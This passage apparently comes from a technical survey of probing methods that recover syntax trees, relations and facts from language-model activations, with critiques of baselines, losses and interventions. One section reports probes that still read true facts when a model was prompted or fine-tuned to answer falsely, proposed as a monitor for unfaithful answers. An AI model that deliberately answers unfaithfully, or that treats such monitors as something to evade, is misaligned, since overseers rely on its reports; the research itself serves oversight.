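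A simpler explanation for much of the distance result may be that the probe reads each number's position in the answer. In the correct answer "6 0 5 3 4", as on every shortest path, the tree distance between any two nodes equals the number of places between them in the list, so position would be enough for half of the tasks. Reading positions would also work on deeper trees, and positions would stop matching tree distances when the answer is wrong, which is when the probe did worse. Using two dimensions instead of five hardly changed the error, as one would expect if the probe were placing the nodes along a line. Shuffling the nodes doesn't test this explanation, because it also breaks the link between distance and position.

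Paths that turn back are a better test. In "6 0 2 0 5 3 4", the two mentions of node 0 are two places apart in the list but 0 steps apart in the tree. Dawes and colleagues plot such paths, and the points resemble the tree, but they chose most of these examples for their quality. Scoring only the pairs whose distances in the list and the tree differ would show whether the points reflect the tree or just positions in the list.

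Dawes and colleagues found a subspace in which distances along the answer resemble distances in the tree. This is much weaker evidence that a model holds a tree than the work on syntax provides. They did not apply a reconstruction rule, and in most cases their data would not have let them rebuild the whole tree. A shortest path passes through at most five of the seven nodes in the tree above, so the probes get no data on the rest. Ordinary distance also can't match the whole tree exactly, because nodes 0 and 3 each have three neighbours.

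### Steps in a mathematical argument

Dawes and colleagues also looked for hierarchy in solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They collected 400 solutions from each of the two 14B models and used another language model to label which earlier steps each step relied on. These dependencies usually don't form a tree, since one step can depend on several others. Each step's activation is the average of its tokens' activations.

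The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. These correlations are modest, and the graphs used as ground truth are uncertain because a language model inferred them. Later steps also tend to be deeper in the graph, so the order of the text could explain some of the depth correlation.

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the models use these subspaces by removing them from the activations and having the models try the problems again. They counted only problems a model had originally solved, and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size.

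| Removed from the activations | Accuracy lost, reasoning model | Accuracy lost, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |
| Depth direction | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
| Both distance and depth | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |

Removing the distance subspace made the reasoning model lose 20 of its 364 correct answers, compared with 10 for the random subspace. Chance could explain much of that gap, and removing the depth subspace as well made the loss smaller. The chat model lost 103 of its 305 correct answers, compared with 19 for the random subspace, a difference that is clearly not due to chance. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated in one place, and don't conclude that it represents hierarchy better.

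A random subspace is a weak baseline. The probes use only the ten directions along which the activations vary most, while a few random directions out of thousands contain almost none of that variation. Removing any of the main directions might do as much damage as removing the probes' subspace. The path-finding experiment made a fairer comparison. Removing the probes' six dimensions from the 14B reasoning model lowered accuracy about as much as removing the first six principal components of its reasoning text. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the subspace, but this doesn't show that the reason is that the subspace represents hierarchy.

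Results were mixed on questions from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. The depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91, while the distance probe reached only 0.37, the reverse of the pattern for path-finding. On questions about common ancestors, removing the subspace made 16 of 33 correct answers wrong but corrected 16 of 49 wrong ones, so overall accuracy didn't change.

### Relations described in a text

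Distances show which things are linked, but many structures also depend on the kind of link. "The ball is left of the plane" and "The ball is below the plane" describe different scenes with the same distances. The Polar Probe distinguishes kinds of link in syntax by giving each type of relation its own direction. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* extends this method to five kinds of description: the order of variables by size, objects on a grid, who helps or follows whom, family trees and metro maps.

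The study controls for position more carefully than *H-Probes* does. Its prompts describe the relations in random order, then list all the items in a fixed order in a question such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" The probe reads the activations of the names in this list. Since the order never changes, an item's place in the list contains no information about the relations.

The probe also trains on the ranking of distances instead of their size, so squaring them makes no difference. Training used 30 structures, each described in 20 ways, and testing used 50 new ones. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and true distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80. For relation types, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both correlations were close to zero in a randomly initialised version of the model. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of this performance.

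Some relations can't be directions. If "mother of" and "father of" are fixed steps in space, then a mother's father and a father's mother end up at the same point, because vectors can be added in any order. The problem is worse for "sister of", because two sisters are each the sister of the other. The step would have to equal its own reverse, and only a step of length zero does. The study therefore gives siblings no direction and uses them only for distances.

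Grids suit this geometry better, but not perfectly. An object two places right and two places up from another is four steps away along the grid but only 2.83 units away in a straight line, while an object three places to the right is three steps and 3 units away. The probe would therefore rank the two pairs in the wrong order even if the model stored a flawless map. Larger layouts contain more such pairs, which may be one reason the scores fell as the number of items grew. They fell most steeply for relation types in metro maps and in the descriptions of who helps whom, where adding two items cut the score by more than half.

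New wordings such as "leftward of" lowered the scores slightly, but unfamiliar item names lowered them much more, so part of what the probe learned was tied to particular words. In family trees, relation types were already fairly easy to recover in the early layers, probably because first names indicate gender. The subspaces for the five domains had little in common, except those for grids and the order of variables, so the probe doesn't seem to have found one general code for relations.

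Some evidence suggests that the model uses the directions. Adding the vector for a relation to the activation of the correct answer made that answer more likely, and subtracting it made the answer less likely. These effects were strongest in the middle layers. Llama also tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe made larger errors in relation type. Errors in distance were not linked to its answers in this way.

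The study reports how well the distances and types match, but it doesn't build graphs from them. A minimum spanning tree wouldn't work because, for example, four objects in a square have four relations and a spanning tree keeps only three. If the number of edges weren't known in advance, choosing them would need a cutoff, which has the problems of scale described earlier.

### Statements about a scene

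A set of facts can also be the target. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) wanted to recover the statements LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from a model's activations on the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru". There are too many possible sets of statements to train a probe for each, so they split the task into two parts, identifying the names and attributes and determining which of them belong together.

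The first part uses four ordinary linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe predicts which item from its list, if any, a token represents. The second part uses a binding similarity, a number for each pair of tokens that should be high for "Alice" and "Laos" and low for "Alice" and "Peru".

The reconstruction rule assigns each attribute the probes find to the name with the highest binding similarity. It needs no separate probe for the relation, because a country always goes with "lives in" and a food with "likes to eat". The rule resembles the one for directed syntax trees that attaches each word to the nearest shallower word. Here, names are on one level and attributes are on the next.

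Binding similarity builds on a discovery that Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had made about how models keep track of such pairs. The activation of "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector that marks which pair it belongs to:

activation of "Alice" = content("Alice") + binding(pair 1)

"Laos" has a matching marker for pair 1, and "Bob" and "Peru" have markers for pair 2. Swapping the markers of "Alice" and "Bob" makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Peru.

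Feng and colleagues located the space of these markers through the model's own answers:

1. Move the markers of the two names to their midpoint and do the same for the countries, so that the model can only guess who lives where.
2. Add a small vector *x* to one name and *y* to its country, and subtract the same vectors from the other pair.
3. Measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if *x* and *y* work as matching markers.
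4. Differentiate *F* with respect to *x* and then *y*. The result is a matrix that shows which directions match, and its 50 most important dimensions form the binding subspace.

Unlike a structural probe, which learns its map from gold distances, this method finds directions that change the model's answers. Finding such a direction is already evidence that the model uses it, at least in these simple texts.

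Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Each text contained six facts about two people. The researchers trained the probes only on template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly.

| Text | All six facts right, probes | All six facts right, asking the model | Overlap with the true facts, probes | Overlap, asking the model |
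|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The overlap is the number of correct statements divided by the number of different statements in the two sets combined. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one lowered the overlap to about 0.33, which is what guessing would give. Assigning each attribute to one of two people at random gets three of the six facts right on average, and the two sets then contain nine different statements. The binding subspace is therefore essential for putting the facts together.

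Most of the errors on harder texts come from failing to recognise the words. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. If the four word probes failed independently, all four would succeed on about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, so binding would account for fairly little of the loss.

The probes also stayed accurate when the model's answers did not. When the prompt began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave all six facts correctly for only 7% of the template texts, while the probes recovered them for 98%. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, the overlap fell to zero for its answers but was still 0.68 for the probes. They conclude that a model can represent a text faithfully while answering unfaithfully, and that probes like these could help monitor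 models. The tests support this for facts stated openly in a short text. In a test on gender stereotypes, the probes were also biased, though less than the model's answers.

The method handles only three kinds of statement and relies on fixed lists of words. It is unreliable for texts about more than two people. In a text about three people, the similarity didn't clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping their markers still changed the answers as expected. The binding subspace also partly reflects token order.

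Scenes that change are harder still to recover. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models descriptions of boxes whose contents change and trained probes to find which objects are where. In Llama 3.1 70B, the final token's activation did not encode the contents of all the boxes. A probe trained to read the whole current state from that activation would therefore fail, even if the model could work out the contents of each box when asked. Feng and colleagues say their method would need to handle changes of state before it could cover larger worlds.

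### When distance is not enough

In all these cases, at least one of the quantities belongs to a pair of items, and a linear map into a fairly small space is enough to estimate it. The cases differ in how much of the syntax probe had to change:

| Structure | Does tree distance determine it? | New quantity | Rule for rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | No, inner nodes have no tokens | Heights and labels of gaps | Repeated cuts |
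| Family tree of bacteria | Yes, from distances between species | None | Not run; must add ancestors |
| Trees in a prompt | Yes, with depths for the root | None | Not run; a spanning tree would do |
| Relations in a text | No, relations differ in type | Direction for each type | Not run; must allow loops |
| Facts about people | No, the words matter too | Word identity and binding similarity | Assign each attribute to the best-matching name |

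New data alone is enough when every item has an activation and two structures with the same distances count as the same structure. If different structures have the same distances, the probe needs another quantity to tell them apart, however much data there is. One can test this before training by writing down the true values and trying to rebuild the structure from them by hand.

The bacterial example shows that missing nodes don't always require a new quantity. Syntax trees for code and evolutionary trees both have inner nodes that the model never sees. In an evolutionary tree, the lengths of the branches between living species determine where their ancestors belong. In a syntax tree, the labels of the inner nodes are part of the target, and distances between tokens don't supply them.

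## Checking that the structure comes from the model and not from the probe

A probe can rebuild a tree correctly even if the model computed few or none of the relations between its words. Three rules are enough to parse "The dog chased a cat yesterday": an article depends on the next noun, a noun depends on the nearest verb, and an adverb depends on the nearest verb. These rules require only each word's part of speech and position, and most models' activations contain both. A probe trained on thousands of gold trees could learn similar rules from the labels and apply them to new sentences.

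Hewitt and Manning's baselines rule out the simplest ways a probe could produce the structure itself, such as by linking neighbouring words. Later checks change one part of the experiment, such as the labels, the loss or the words, to see whether the result still holds.

### Random labels

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which test how much a probe can learn by memorising. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" is always 7 and "cat" is always 31, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have recognised each word and memorised its label. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

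One can check a tree probe by training it on random trees instead of real ones. When Limisiewicz and Mareček did this, their probes fitted the random trees far worse than the real ones, even on the training sentences.

This is unsurprising given the probe's size. Vigneaux and colleagues count about 800,000 edges in the training sections of the Penn Treebank, whereas a 64-row probe for the smaller BERT has 49,152 parameters. But real trees are much more regular than random ones. About 78,000 of those edges link an article or similar word to its noun, and a single rule covers nearly all of them. A control task therefore shows that a probe can't memorise arbitrary trees, but the probe may still have learned rules of grammar from its labels. Shuffled trees, which Dawes and colleagues used as a baseline for paths through a tree, have a similar weakness.

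### The same map with a parser's loss

A probe's score also depends on its training loss. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe's linear map as a parser, to get only the edges right, which raised its UUAS in most languages but lowered its distance correlation. They used what parsing researchers call a perceptron loss. For each sentence, the loss is

total length of the gold edges − total length of the minimum spanning tree

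No tree is shorter than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is 0 if the two trees match and usually positive if they don't. In the invented measurements where "yesterday" is 1.5 from "chased" but only 1.2 from "cat", the gold edges add up to 5.4 and the spanning tree's edges to 5.1, so the loss is 0.3. Training then moves "yesterday" closer to "chased" and away from "cat". The distance between the two articles doesn't affect this loss, but the structural probe's loss counts it like any other distance.

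The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences each in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser's distance correlations were especially low in Japanese and Arabic, perhaps because their treebanks have longer sentences.

Both maps had the same form and took the same activations as input, so the parser's lead of 11.1 points of UUAS in English must come from how the maps were trained. UUAS therefore doesn't directly measure how much syntax a model encodes. A comparison of two models is safer if the same model scores higher under both losses. Hall Maudslay and colleagues couldn't test this because they used only one layer of one model.

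A reviewer of the paper by Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that if the loss has a built-in tree constraint, researchers can no longer tell whether the probe found the trees "organically". They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. They also argued that a small parser and a probe differ only in the researcher's intent.

The reply is right about the labels, because both losses train the map on which words to link. The reviewer still has a point about the geometry, because the parser's loss doesn't train the map to make the distances between unlinked words tree-like. But either probe could have learned rules about word classes, so both need the remaining checks.

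### Nonsense words

A probe that relies on what words mean should do worse on sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this using "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They built 1,361 words by adding regular endings to made-up English syllables that an earlier study had checked for plausibility. They then replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with made-up words of the same grammatical form, which leaves the gold trees unchanged. For example, "The dog chases a cat" might become "The glorb snarps a fleth".

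They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT), and tested them on both kinds of sentence. One probe used the structural loss and the other the parser's loss. They also used stronger baselines than a chain:

- The majority tree ignores the words. For each sentence length, it joins the positions that the training trees link most often.
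- The word-and-position baseline trains a probe on context-free word vectors combined with BERT's vectors for word position. It can use the identity and place of each word but has no information about the rest of the sentence.

With the parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of the word-and-position baseline. With the structural loss, BERT's lead over the majority tree in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

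Hall Maudslay and Cotterell report that BERT's lead fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. These percentages are large mainly because the leads were small to begin with. The majority tree scores the same on both sets of sentences, so BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. It is more worrying that a tree that ignores the words scores so well on this measure. Undirected trees without labels are fairly easy to guess, because five words have only 125 of them and some are much more common than others. If every edge also had a direction and one of 36 labels, there would be over a billion.

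Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes use meaning as well as syntax, so researchers should not cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They leave open whether the models encode syntax, because the problem might be in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few made-up words for that.

Contrary to what some researchers argue, a probe that really extracts syntax should do worse on nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones, because meaning sometimes determines the tree. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", "with a fork" belongs with "ate", but in "She ate the pizza with olives", "with olives" belongs with "pizza". If the nouns are nonsense, no reader could know which tree is right, so even a perfect parser would get some sentences wrong.

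The spelling may also have hurt the models' results. When a model split a word into several tokens, the probe used only the first, which may not include the ending that identifies a plural or a verb. BERT and RoBERTa can pass information about the ending back to the first token, but GPT-2 can't because it processes text from left to right. This may help explain why GPT-2 did worst. Averaging over all of a word's tokens, as most other studies do, would test this.

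BERT's lead of 20.4 points is the best evidence here that the model contributes something. The word-and-position baseline could have learned rules like the three at the start of this section, yet BERT was still far ahead on words that neither it nor the probe had seen.

### Unlikely words and distant words

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* separates meaning from structure in another way, by testing whether the probe's accuracy depends on each word's surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the word in its context. A probe that relied on familiar combinations of words should do worse when a word is unexpected, but surprisal had little effect on accuracy in ordinary text. In artificial sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was.

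The study suggests that probes should do better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. This may be true of sentences like Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", but the Jabberwocky results show that it can't be true of all nonsense. "Ideas" is surprising after "green", but it appears as a noun many times in the model's training data, whereas "glorb" does not.

Linear distance matters much more. To separate it from depth, the researchers generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary, with up to three levels of nesting. Sentences of the following three kinds have two:

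- The girl near the teacher behind the baker sings.
- The girl that the teacher that the baker knows admires sings.
- The teacher thinks that the baker hopes that the girl sings.

In the second sentence, "baker" and "knows" are neighbours, "teacher" and "admires" are five places apart, and "girl" and "sings" are nine places apart. The probe did best on the innermost pair, which is the deepest in the tree, and worst on the outermost pair, so linear distance mattered more than depth. Depth still had some effect, because the probe was less likely to link the innermost subject and verb, which are always neighbours, when the sentence had more levels. On these pairs, the trained probes did no better than distances between raw activations.

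A bias towards neighbouring words doesn't fully explain the results of the Polar Probe, which reads edge types as well as distances. Both nouns agree with the verb in "The mouse by the cat moves", but only "mouse" does in "The mouse by the cats moves". The words are in the same positions in both sentences, yet the probe linked the subject to the verb more often in the second. It also made more errors when the verb didn't agree with its subject, as in "The mouse by the cat move".

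So the probe uses more than word position, but the result doesn't show that the model has already linked subject and verb. If the activations of nouns and verbs both include a feature for singular or plural, the probe's map can turn a mismatch in that feature into extra distance. That would put "cats" farther from "moves" even if the model hadn't compared the two words.

The errors with distant words may come from the many short edges in the training data, but the study also suggests that the model may encode syntax non-linearly or may itself get the structure wrong. For future work, the study recommends training a probe on sentences with many long edges to show how much the training data matters.

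### Scoring each relation separately

An overall UUAS doesn't show whether a probe does well only on easy edges, so Vigneaux and colleagues scored each relation separately. The easiest relations include fixed expressions, passive auxiliaries, and the link between "there" and its verb in "there is". The hardest include adverbial clauses and loosely attached clauses, as in "I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer". Scores are higher for objects than for subjects.

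The first of their two main predictors is linear distance. At least 90% of the edges in fixed expressions join neighbouring words, so a chain linking each word to the next would also recover nearly all of them. A high probe score on fixed expressions is therefore weak evidence about the model. For adverbial clauses, 10% of the edges span 17 words or more, so it would help to report the chain's score for each relation beside the probe's.

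Clauses such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies" are more informative. The distance between the two verbs, here "think" and "needs", varies more in this relation than in any other, yet the probe's accuracy on BERT hardly falls as the distance grows, which a probe that only linked nearby words could not achieve.

The second predictor is how varied the heads of a relation are. If *p*(*x*) is the share of a relation's edges that have *x* as their head, and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of two words on a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of the heads is

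−Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ Σᵧ *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*)

Suppose a relation has four equally common heads. If they are completely unlike one another, each inner sum is 1/4 and the diversity is 2 bits. If they form two pairs of near-synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", each inner sum is close to 1/2 and the diversity is about 1 bit. The similarities come from a separate set of word vectors, but using BERT's own activations gave almost the same result.

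For the smaller BERT, each extra bit of diversity goes with a score about 8 points lower. Doubling the length of every edge goes with a score about 17 points lower. The regression also includes the spread of the distances, and relations with more varied distances do somewhat better than their average distance would suggest. The pattern is similar in the four other models, of which the largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters:

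| Model | Best UUAS | Variation explained | Effect of one bit of head diversity | Effect of mean log distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 81.5 | 74% | −0.082 | −0.252 |
| DeBERTa | 78.8 | 61% | −0.067 | −0.226 |
| ModernBERT | 76.2 | 70% | −0.056 | −0.216 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 | 74% | −0.076 | −0.218 |
| GPT-J | 78.3 | 75% | −0.069 | −0.193 |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | 9.3 | 20% | +0.014 | −0.002 |

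Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that the agreement between models reflects something about language, or about how models of this kind represent it. But the five models also share the probe and the treebank. A linear map trained mostly on short edges might do badly on long ones in any model, so the agreement doesn't show whether the limit comes from the models or the probe.

Vigneaux and colleagues test whether the method alone could produce the pattern by using a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order (last row of the table). Such a model can learn which words occur together but not how word order works. For this model, the effect of distance almost disappears and the effect of head diversity changes sign. They conclude that the pattern does not come from the scoring method or the treebank.

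This conclusion is weaker than it looks. A tree drawn at random for a twenty-word sentence has a 10% chance of containing any given edge, so a UUAS of 9.3 is about what guessing would give. When every relation scores close to zero, no predictor can have a large effect on the scores. The comparison still shows that the probe can't recover correct trees from just any set of activations.

The score for the model trained on shuffled text is also surprisingly low. Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 26.8 on word vectors without any context, and the shuffled-text model should at least encode which word is which. Either its vectors contain very little about word class, or something in the experiment lowered the score. Probing the model's activations for a simpler property, such as part of speech, would help show which.

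### Differences that the labels cannot teach

Another approach is to look for differences that the probe could not have learned from its labels. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* does this with three kinds of question, ending in "see him eat", "think he ate" and "expect him to eat". The intended trees put the embedded subject one step from its verb in all three, so a probe that only reproduced them would return the same distance each time. Instead, the distance was shortest with "think", longer with "see" and longest with "expect".

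The paper relates this to the phases of Chomsky's minimalist theory. In its analysis, "he ate" is inside a phase that holds the subject and verb together, while "him to eat" has a phase boundary between the subject and the verb and no such larger phase around it. The theory also predicts that the distance from "what" to the embedded subject should grow from "see" to "expect" to "think", because "what" starts out as the object of "eat" and crosses one, two and three phase boundaries respectively on its way to the front. The distance was longest with "think" in all 13 models, but the smaller increase from "see" to "expect" appeared in only 10.

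The difference in distance could come from the different meanings of "think" and "expect". "Expect" can introduce both kinds of clause, so the researchers also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" In all 13 models, the distance from subject to verb was again longer in the second sentence, typically by 0.2 to 0.4. In 11 models, the distance was shorter with "think" for all 20 embedded verbs, so the result doesn't depend on a few common phrases.

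A more serious doubt concerns the labels, because the argument requires the gold distance to be the same in all three questions. The researchers checked this with an automatic parser, which gave the same distance from subject to verb in 98.8% of 1,000 sets of questions. But the probes learned from the English Web Treebank, not from that parser. The paper mentions another analysis, in which "him" depends on the main verb, so it is two steps from "eat".

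If the treebank uses that analysis for "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", the probes learned a distance of 2 for those clauses and 1 for "he ate". This would explain the shorter distance with "think", and the extra "to" could explain the longer distance with "expect". The comparison that uses "expect" in both questions has the same problem. Someone could check this quickly by looking up how the treebank annotates such clauses. Until then, the result is only tentative evidence for structure beyond the labels.

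The idea behind the test is still useful because holding the gold distance constant removes the probe's easiest way of producing a difference, although changing the words can also change the measured distance. The paper also intervenes directly on the activations, an experiment that belongs with the tests of whether a model uses the structure.

### Predicting the activations

All the probes so far predict linguistic properties from activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse with an encoding probe, which uses regularised linear regression to predict a token's activation from a list of its known properties. The probe's score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the regression doesn't predict.

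To measure what one group of properties contributes, researchers remove it from the list, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the full list leaves 60% unexplained, and the list without syntax leaves 63%. Syntax then explains 3% of the total variance beyond what the other properties explain. If the unexplained share had stayed at 60%, a probe's success at reading syntax could be a by-product of information about the words.

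Shen and colleagues applied this to the smaller BERT, using about 180,000 tokens of audiobook text. They represented the words with context-free vectors and used an automatic parser to get the syntactic properties, including part of speech, relation type and depth in the tree. Removing the syntax did damage at every layer, though always less than removing the words. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone can explain.

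This is relevant evidence, but the syntactic group also included word position and sentence length. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the start, so some of the damage may come from losing position. Moving these two properties into their own group would be an easy improvement. The method also predicts one activation at a time from the properties of one token, so it doesn't test distances between words. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the groups, because a larger or more detailed group has an advantage.

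The encoding probe is more convincing as a warning that an ordinary probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of the activations a feature explains. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe lowered its performance more than removing the speaker. In a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds in the top layers, although the sounds explained almost none of the variation in the activations there. A structural probe could likewise recover good trees from a very small part of the variation in the activations.

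Conditional probing, an older method, predicts structure from activations, as probes usually do. It compares a probe given only a known property, such as word identity, with one given both that property and the activation. If the second probe does better, the activation must contain useful information beyond the known property. For syntax trees, the known properties should include position as well as word identity.

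### A checklist

1. Train the same probe on random labels or trees. If it scores nearly as well as on real ones, use a smaller probe.
2. Fit the probe to an untrained model and to context-free word vectors with positions added. Report how far the real model is ahead of them, and of the chain and the majority tree.
3. Repeat any comparison between models or layers with a second loss. If the order changes, the comparison depends on the probe.
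4. Replace the content words with made-up ones, and give the baselines the same sentences. If the lead over the baselines disappears, the probe was relying on familiar words.
5. Score each relation at each linear distance. If the probe beats the chain only on short edges, it has mostly learned to link neighbours.
6. Include sentences in which the nearest noun is not the subject, with and without a difference in number.
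7. When comparing sentences that should have equal gold distances, confirm this in the treebank that trained the probe.
8. Predict the activations from words, position and syntax as three separate groups. If removing syntax makes no difference, the probe's trees may be a by-product of the other two.

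## Checking that the model uses the structure

Even a structure that comes from the model may have no effect on its output, as with the board in the single-layer Othello model. The same could be true of syntax trees if no later layer uses the distances the probe finds.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) describes the problem by splitting a model at one layer. The probe uses some features of the activations at that layer, and the remaining layers use some features to compute the output. The two sets of features may be the same, overlap or have nothing in common, and the probe's accuracy depends only on the features it uses.

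To test whether a model uses the structure, researchers either compare probe scores with behaviour or change the activations and see how the output changes. The comparison shows whether models whose trees a probe recovers more accurately are also better at grammar.

### Comparing probe scores with behaviour

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. It measured behaviour with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and "The guests who conceal every waiter donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The pairs form 67 datasets covering 13 phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement.

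For each model, they trained a structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a "head word" probe, which picks each word's head using distances between mapped vectors. The training trees came from an automatic parser run on the Penn Treebank. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its activation.

They also trained a control probe, because a model with better activations overall might do well on both syntax probes and BLiMP. The control probe's task requires good activations but no syntax. It takes two words of the same part of speech and estimates how far apart they are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

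They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, so that each model supplied one point for a regression:

BLiMP accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × probe score

| Probe | Slope *β*₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's best layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
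| Control, at the head word probe's best layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that 10 more points of UUAS are associated with 1.3 more points of accuracy. The *p*-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the two scores were unrelated. Adjusted *R*² is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe's score explains, and it can fall below zero when the score explains nothing. The only result that reached the usual significance threshold of *p* < 0.05 came from a control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax.

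The results for individual phenomena were similar. After correcting for the number of phenomena tested, the structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, which involves choosing between words like "herself" and "themselves". For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to matter, the slope was slightly negative and far from significant. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so Agarwal and colleagues advise against reading much into a single success.

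For four difficult datasets, they then checked whether the tree rebuilt from each model's activations contained the one edge that should decide the pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this is the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four datasets, the probe's success on the edge matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Finally, they tested whether UUAS was higher on the sentences whose pairs a model got right. At least five models showed this in only 8 of the 67 datasets.

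### Why the scores might not match

One explanation is that the probe misses what the models use to get the pairs right. UUAS counts all edges equally, but a pair usually depends on only one or two. "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" has six edges, so a probe that misses only the edge between "guests" and "donate" still scores 83. The test of single edges avoids this problem, but which edge matters depends on the annotation scheme. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", the verb that agrees with "plays" is "have", but Universal Dependencies links "plays" to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues had to drop such sentences, which left 236 and 345 pairs in the two agreement datasets.

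The match rate is also a weak measure. Suppose the probe finds the edge in half of the sentences and the model gets 80% of the pairs right. If the two results were unrelated, they would match 50% of the time. Even if the model got every pair right where the probe found the edge, the match rate would be only 70%. A rate of 40 to 60% therefore suggests a weak link at best, but it is closer to the maximum than it seems.

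BLiMP may also measure something other than syntax trees. Its examples with irregular verb forms test knowledge of individual words, and a model could choose "donate" over "donates" by remembering that the first noun was plural. The scoring also differs between models. Agarwal and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the words in order for models that read from left to right, but use a substitute score for models like BERT, computed by hiding each word in turn.

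The third possibility is that the scores vary too little to reveal a relation. Most models have a UUAS between about 65 and 80 and an accuracy between about 78% and 86%. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the models are different sizes of the same design and so are not independent.

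Models may use the probed structure even if probe scores don't predict their accuracy, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they say the lack of predictive power "preempts" the question of whether models use it. Suppose all 32 models relied on their trees equally well and differed on BLiMP only because some had learned more about individual words. Probe scores would then fail to predict accuracy, even though every model used its tree. The study is good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by their command of grammar, but finding out whether a particular model uses its tree requires an intervention.

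### Changing the tree inside BERT

The simplest intervention is ablation, as when Dawes and colleagues removed the distance subspace. Ablation can show that a model depends on some part of its activations, but not that it uses that part as a tree. Tucker and colleagues instead changed the activations until a probe recovered a different tree from them, then checked whether the model's predictions changed to match the new tree.

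They used ambiguous sentences, so that both trees were valid. One of them was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where BERT has to fill the gap. With "was", the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling. With "were", the woman saw that both were falling. In a standard dependency analysis, the two trees differ in distances such as these:

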